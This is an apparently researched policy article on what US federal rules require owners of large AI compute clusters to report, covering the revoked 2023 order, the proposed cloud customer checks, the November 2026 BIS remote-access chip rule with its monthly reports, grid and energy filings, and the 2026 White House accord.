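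Biden dealt with foreign users of American hardware separately, in section 4.2(c). He was concerned that foreign hackers might rent American machines to train a model that helps with cyberattacks. The reporting duty fell on providers of "infrastructure as a service", companies that rent out computing power. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains both duties.

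| | Cluster owners, 4.2(a)(ii) | Cloud providers, 4.2(c) |
|---|---|---|
| What they report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a large cluster | A foreign customer's use of their service to train a large AI model |
| Minimum contents | Existence, location and total computing power | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
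| Commerce's proposed rule | September 2024 | January 2024 |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Obama declared one over cyberattacks in April 2015. That law suits a rule about foreign customers, but it would not have let Commerce require an American company to report a cluster that only Americans use. Biden therefore needed the Defense Production Act for the cluster reports.

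By default, a model counted for the cloud reports only if the customer trained it on a cluster that met the full cluster definition. Each report would therefore still have implied that such a cluster existed, without revealing its location.

Biden also wanted to cover foreign resellers, which rent American computing power and resell it. A provider would have had to collect the same information from its resellers, pass it to Commerce, and stop supplying any reseller that refused. Resellers would also have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from. Commerce could have exempted providers or resellers that followed good security practices.

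Commerce combined the identity checks and the training reports in its January 2024 proposal. It is not known to have finalized or withdrawn that proposal, so providers do not file reports under it. Export Compliance Daily's 2025 list includes a rule on cloud computing products under "Proposed Rule Stage", but that rule belongs to a program on technology supply chain security, so it appears to be a different project.

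The national emergency remained in effect after the revocation, as Trump told Congress in his March 2025 letter. The proposal's identity checks for foreign cloud customers also still have a presidential instruction behind them, because neither of his January 2025 orders revoked the January 19, 2021 order in which he told Commerce to propose them. The instruction for the proposal's reports on training runs ended on January 20, 2025, so Commerce would need a new one or would have to argue that the 2021 order is broad enough to cover them.

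### Data centers on federal land

Trump left one of Biden's orders on AI hardware, Executive Order 14141, in place in January 2025, as The Conference Board, a business research group, noted at the time. Biden had signed it on January 14, six days before leaving office. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites on their land that private companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers". The departments were to name the sites by February 28 and invite bids by March 31. Biden wanted the companies to have their permits by the end of 2025 and to be running the data centers by the end of 2027.

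*Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier AI data center as one that could develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best models of its day. This standard rises as models improve, so it does not become outdated the way a fixed speed of 10^20 OP/s does. But an owner would struggle to apply it without knowing what time frame is reasonable or how closely the model must match the best ones. This vagueness does less harm in a competition for leases, where the agency picks the winners, than in a reporting duty with criminal penalties.

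Under Biden's program, companies had to pay for the infrastructure they needed, including new power plants, and match their electricity use with new clean generation. Biden also called for high labor standards, consultation with nearby communities, and better protection of AI laboratories against cyberattacks, physical intrusion and tampering with their supplies.

None of this created a general duty to report clusters, and a company that built on private land could ignore it. As landlord on federal land, the government would have known each site's location and tenant, and it could have made disclosure of the cluster's size a term of the lease. According to Counsel Stack's notes, Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in his own order on data centers.

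## What must cluster owners tell the federal government today?

As far as is publicly known, no federal rule in force in early December 2026 requires the owner of an AI cluster in the United States to report its existence, location or speed. BIS can still send owners a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but an owner that hasn't received one has nothing to file. BIS could send these surveys without announcing them, so some owners may have received one that the public doesn't know about.

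The newest federal rule on AI hardware, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns chips outside the country and took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027. Under some of its conditions, BIS will regularly receive information about chips that American companies own abroad. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older rules used "AI", because Executive Order 14434 changed the official term.

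### Which data centers the November 2026 rule covers

American export controls already barred Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips without a license, even for a site in another country, but the rules on renting were less settled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity falls outside export controls because the seller ships nothing to the customer. A company in China could therefore rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, though BIS now argues that some of these arrangements were already illegal.

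Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center if it knows that the site gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

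The license requirement covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and any "transfer (in-country)", which means a change of user or use within a foreign country. It does not cover chips that a company buys and installs in Texas. If an American cloud company rents 5,000 H100s in Texas to a company based in Shanghai, the new rule requires no license and no report. Commerce is not known to have put the Biden-era requirement to report foreign customers into force.

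For sites abroad, the rule depends on how much computing power restricted customers get, not on the size of the cluster. An owner with 100,000 H100s in Norway needs no license under the data center control if all its customers are European. If it rents 700 of them to restricted companies, it provides 11.1 million TPP, which is still below the threshold. If those customers rent 100 more, the total reaches 12.7 million TPP and the owner needs a license. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer although no chip has moved, and the duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, even a company that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for sites that American companies run.

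*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the total is the sum of the chips' TPP values. On that wording, the length of the rental does not matter, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not. The firm also says it is unclear whether an owner must combine the totals of separate restricted customers. For example, three Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would have 14.2 million TPP together but 4.7 million each.

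The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The definition has no minimum network speed or maximum distance, so it would include two sites in different countries that the 2023 order would have treated as separate. It is also vaguer than a threshold in Gbit/s, which an owner could check against a network switch's rated speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that owners consider keeping the computing they sell to restricted customers separate from the rest.

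### 12 million TPP and 10^20 OP/s

An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the line converts as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is 95 eight-chip servers. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site TechCrunch, gives about 750 chips for both the H100 and its successor, the H200. Rubin chips are rated at 140,000 TPP each, so 86 are enough, a little more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

Converted to TPP, the 2023 order's cluster threshold was about 133 times as high as the new one if operations are counted in 16-bit numbers, and 67 times as high if they are counted in 8-bit numbers. Owners don't have to choose a number format under the new threshold.

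The two thresholds serve different purposes. Commerce wanted to know who could train the largest models, and 758 H100s are too few to do that in a useful time. They would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations at 35% utilization with 16-bit numbers. BIS says the new threshold addresses the danger of restricted companies "training or running" advanced models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

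As training methods improve, a smaller cluster may also be enough. If methods have kept improving at the rate MIRI cited, 758 H100s could now match a 2023 training run of 10^26 operations in about six and a half months. This supports a low threshold for adversaries, though it is an extrapolation. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and expects it to cover more companies than the equivalent threshold in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have.

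### The monthly reports

BIS also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. It considers these countries likely places for diversion to prohibited users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where a separate exception covers only transactions among preapproved entities.

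In the five countries, the license requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In return, BIS gets a report every month. It is due on the first business day of the following month and, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), must identify:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
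- the ultimate destination and any additional end users;
- the export control classification of the product;
- its name and stock number;
- its TPP;
- the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

Lawyers disagree about who has to file. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) places the duty on the American recipient. WilmerHale places it on the supplier, and Morrison Foerster places it on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, which is much the same. The duty more likely falls on the supplier, since a seller knows its own stock numbers and classifications, while a buyer might have to ask for them. The disagreement often doesn't matter. For example, a cloud company that buys chips in California and ships them to its own site in Malaysia is itself the exporter.

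Suppose an American company receives 20,000 H100s at a site in Malaysia, in four deliveries of 5,000 from January to April 2027. The reports would be due on February 1, March 1, April 1 and May 3, and each would show 79 million TPP. By adding up the reports, BIS would know in early May that the company had received about 317 million TPP in Malaysia, a fifth of the old cluster threshold when measured in 16-bit operations. It would also know the chip model, so it could convert the total to any number format.

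BIS would not learn whether all 20,000 chips were in one building, whether a fast network connected them, or whether they were running. "Ultimate destination" may mean no more than a country or a consignee's address. The company could probably move the chips between two of its Malaysian buildings without filing a new report, because neither the user nor the use would change. Each report would cover a past transaction, so BIS would get no warning of a site planned for next year.

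Any sales record has these limits, but the reports now give BIS roughly the purchase records that Chaudhry wanted for the five countries, at least for American buyers. The law firms' summaries mention no minimum quantity. BIS can follow an American company's chips into Malaysia month by month, but it has no comparable record for the same company's chips in Texas.

Owners of clusters in Malaysia may also have to report to the Malaysian government. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports, as well as their power use, which the American reports do not cover.

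### Other filings that the rule creates

An owner abroad with restricted customers may have to apply for a license, which requires telling BIS the purchaser, the consignee, the end user, the items and the intended use. An owner that already had such customers above the threshold has until February 17, 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the owner must have received the license by then, not just applied for it. Otherwise it must stop the service or face "future export restrictions". The firm adds that BIS did not define the "significant volume" of computing that triggers this duty, although WilmerHale thinks BIS had the 12 million TPP in mind.

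Owners don't need a license if their restricted customers use the chips only for recommendations, but a report to BIS is still required. The exception covers systems that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as those behind an online shop or a social media feed. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. WilmerHale says the exporter files the report, so the owner would file it if it had shipped the chips itself.

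BIS also says that companies that broke an older control "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure." It maintains that this control already required a license where a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data center's computing remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements significant but contestable. An owner who agrees with the firm has a reason not to disclose, since a disclosure would concede that a license was necessary.

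Most of the new information will go to chip suppliers instead of the government. Before a sale, a supplier must find out how the foreign data center checks its customers, and whether restricted persons own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. The check extends to those customers' customers, such as a Chinese company for which an Indonesian company rents chips and trains a model. If the data center's owner can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Suppliers must be able to provide this information, so BIS could ask for it later.

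### Whether BIS can regulate remote access

The monthly reports have a firmer legal basis than the control on renting. BIS has long had the power to license chip shipments, and reporting is an ordinary condition of an exemption. The control on renting relies on a broader reading of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's export rules. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" because a restricted company gets the use of the chips whether it buys or rents them.

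WilmerHale doubts that the Act goes that far. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its power to cloud computing, which suggests that officials once thought they needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS could answer that it is regulating a change in how somebody uses an exported chip, which existing rules already cover, rather than the sale of a service. A court would have to decide whether that distinction holds when the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. BIS's announcement also attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

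Export law doesn't help the government count domestic clusters, because it applies only when the destination, user or use is foreign.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule also rescinds the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The framework required a license to export advanced chips to almost anywhere and limited how much computing many countries could import. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework but did not repeal it, so for the next 18 months companies had to work out which parts of the regulations still applied. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance explaining that the older ban on unlicensed sales to restricted companies had never lapsed, as the National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*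 (2026) describes.

The rescission matters because the Diffusion Rule came closer than any other export rule to creating a federal register of data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created a program for trusted data centers, which let approved sites receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule split the program in two, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). "Universal" status let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centers in most of the world under one authorization. "National" status was open to companies from a wider group of countries and covered specified places up to a specified size. Companies with either status had reporting duties.

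According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a company with universal status had to tell BIS 60 days before building or installing a data center in a country it had not already named. This applied only to foreign sites and only to companies that had chosen to join. An American member also had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power, measured in total TPP, in the United States and certain allied countries. To check its compliance, it would have had to add up its chips everywhere, including at home, so BIS could have learned the size of its whole American fleet through an export rule.

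BIS has now removed both kinds of status. It also removed an exception for small orders, which let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The general program for trusted foreign buyers remains, but it no longer has a branch for data centers.

More rules on foreign sites may follow. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Trump has commented on restricting the data centers that American companies operate abroad, though it is unclear what policy he has in mind.

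### Electricity and the grid

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, can require both power companies and major energy consumers to report information, but it does not appear to run a standing mandatory survey of data centers. It collects annual forms from utilities, which report their total sales rather than individual customers' consumption, and from grid-connected power plants of at least 1 megawatt. A cluster owner that builds its own gas plant may therefore have to report the plant's location, capacity and planned generators, but not what the electricity is for.

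In January 2024, the EIA tried to survey one kind of computing site, cryptocurrency mines. It used an emergency approval from the White House budget office to send miners a mandatory questionnaire about their electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey in February. The EIA then agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was mainly about the emergency approval, so it does not show that the agency lacks the power to survey data centers, but it does show that owners of computing hardware may sue over reporting requirements.

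Cluster owners give far more detail to their local utility than to the federal government. To get a connection, a customer must tell the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and when it needs them. Utilities use this information to plan power lines and plants. The requests do not routinely go to the federal government because states largely regulate retail electricity.

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider national terms for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, keeps a register of the companies that must follow them. The register has traditionally listed power companies rather than their customers, but the organization has been studying how to treat large computing loads.

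A register of sites above 20 megawatts would include most new clusters that meet the Biden administration's old reporting threshold, but it would miss a cluster of Nvidia Rubin chips that barely meets it using 8-bit arithmetic. It would also include ordinary cloud data centers and factories.

### The White House accord, Congress and the states

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but none to tell the government about clusters. An auditor might well look at a company's hardware, but would not necessarily report what it found to a federal agency. Amazon,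 Microsoft and Oracle, three of the six companies that own the largest known American sites, did not sign.

Congress has not required cluster owners to report their clusters, and no pending bill is known to repeat the reporting requirement in the 2023 order. The Remote Access Security Act concerns what foreign adversaries can access through the cloud. The Clean Cloud Act, which Democratic senators introduced in 2025, is closer because it would have the government collect electricity data from data centers with more than 100 kilowatts of computing equipment. A few dozen H100 servers could exceed that threshold, but the bill is about emissions and would not require data centers to report computing speed.

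An earlier proposal, outlined in April 2024 by Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues from both parties, would have required companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware to report large purchases and large users to a federal overseer. Romney introduced a bill on AI oversight that December, shortly before he retired, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Bills from the present Congress will lapse in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

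State laws on advanced AI apply to developers of very large models, so they don't fill the gap in federal reporting requirements for cluster owners. These laws include California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A company that owns 100,000 chips and rents them all out has no duty under either law merely because it owns them.

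### What each route would reveal about a cluster

The first row shows the revoked order's cluster clause for comparison. The other rows show reporting routes that exist today, including the voluntary accord and the survey that BIS could send.

| Route | Owner | Location | Computing power | Network | Future plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, cluster clause (revoked) | Yes | Yes | Total speed | Only as a condition for reporting | Clusters being acquired or developed |
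| Commerce survey under section 705 (none known since 2024) | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked |
| Monthly chip reports, five countries | Yes, with ultimate parent | Destination of the shipment | TPP and quantity per shipment | No | No |
| Export license application | Yes, if it receives or uses the chips | Address of the recipient | Chips in the shipment | Not routinely | The planned shipment and its use |
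| EIA power plant forms | Owner of the plant | Yes | No | No | Planned generators |
| Connection request to a utility (not federal) | The customer | Yes | Megawatts only | No | Size and date of the load |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| California and New York laws | Model developers only | No | No | No | No |
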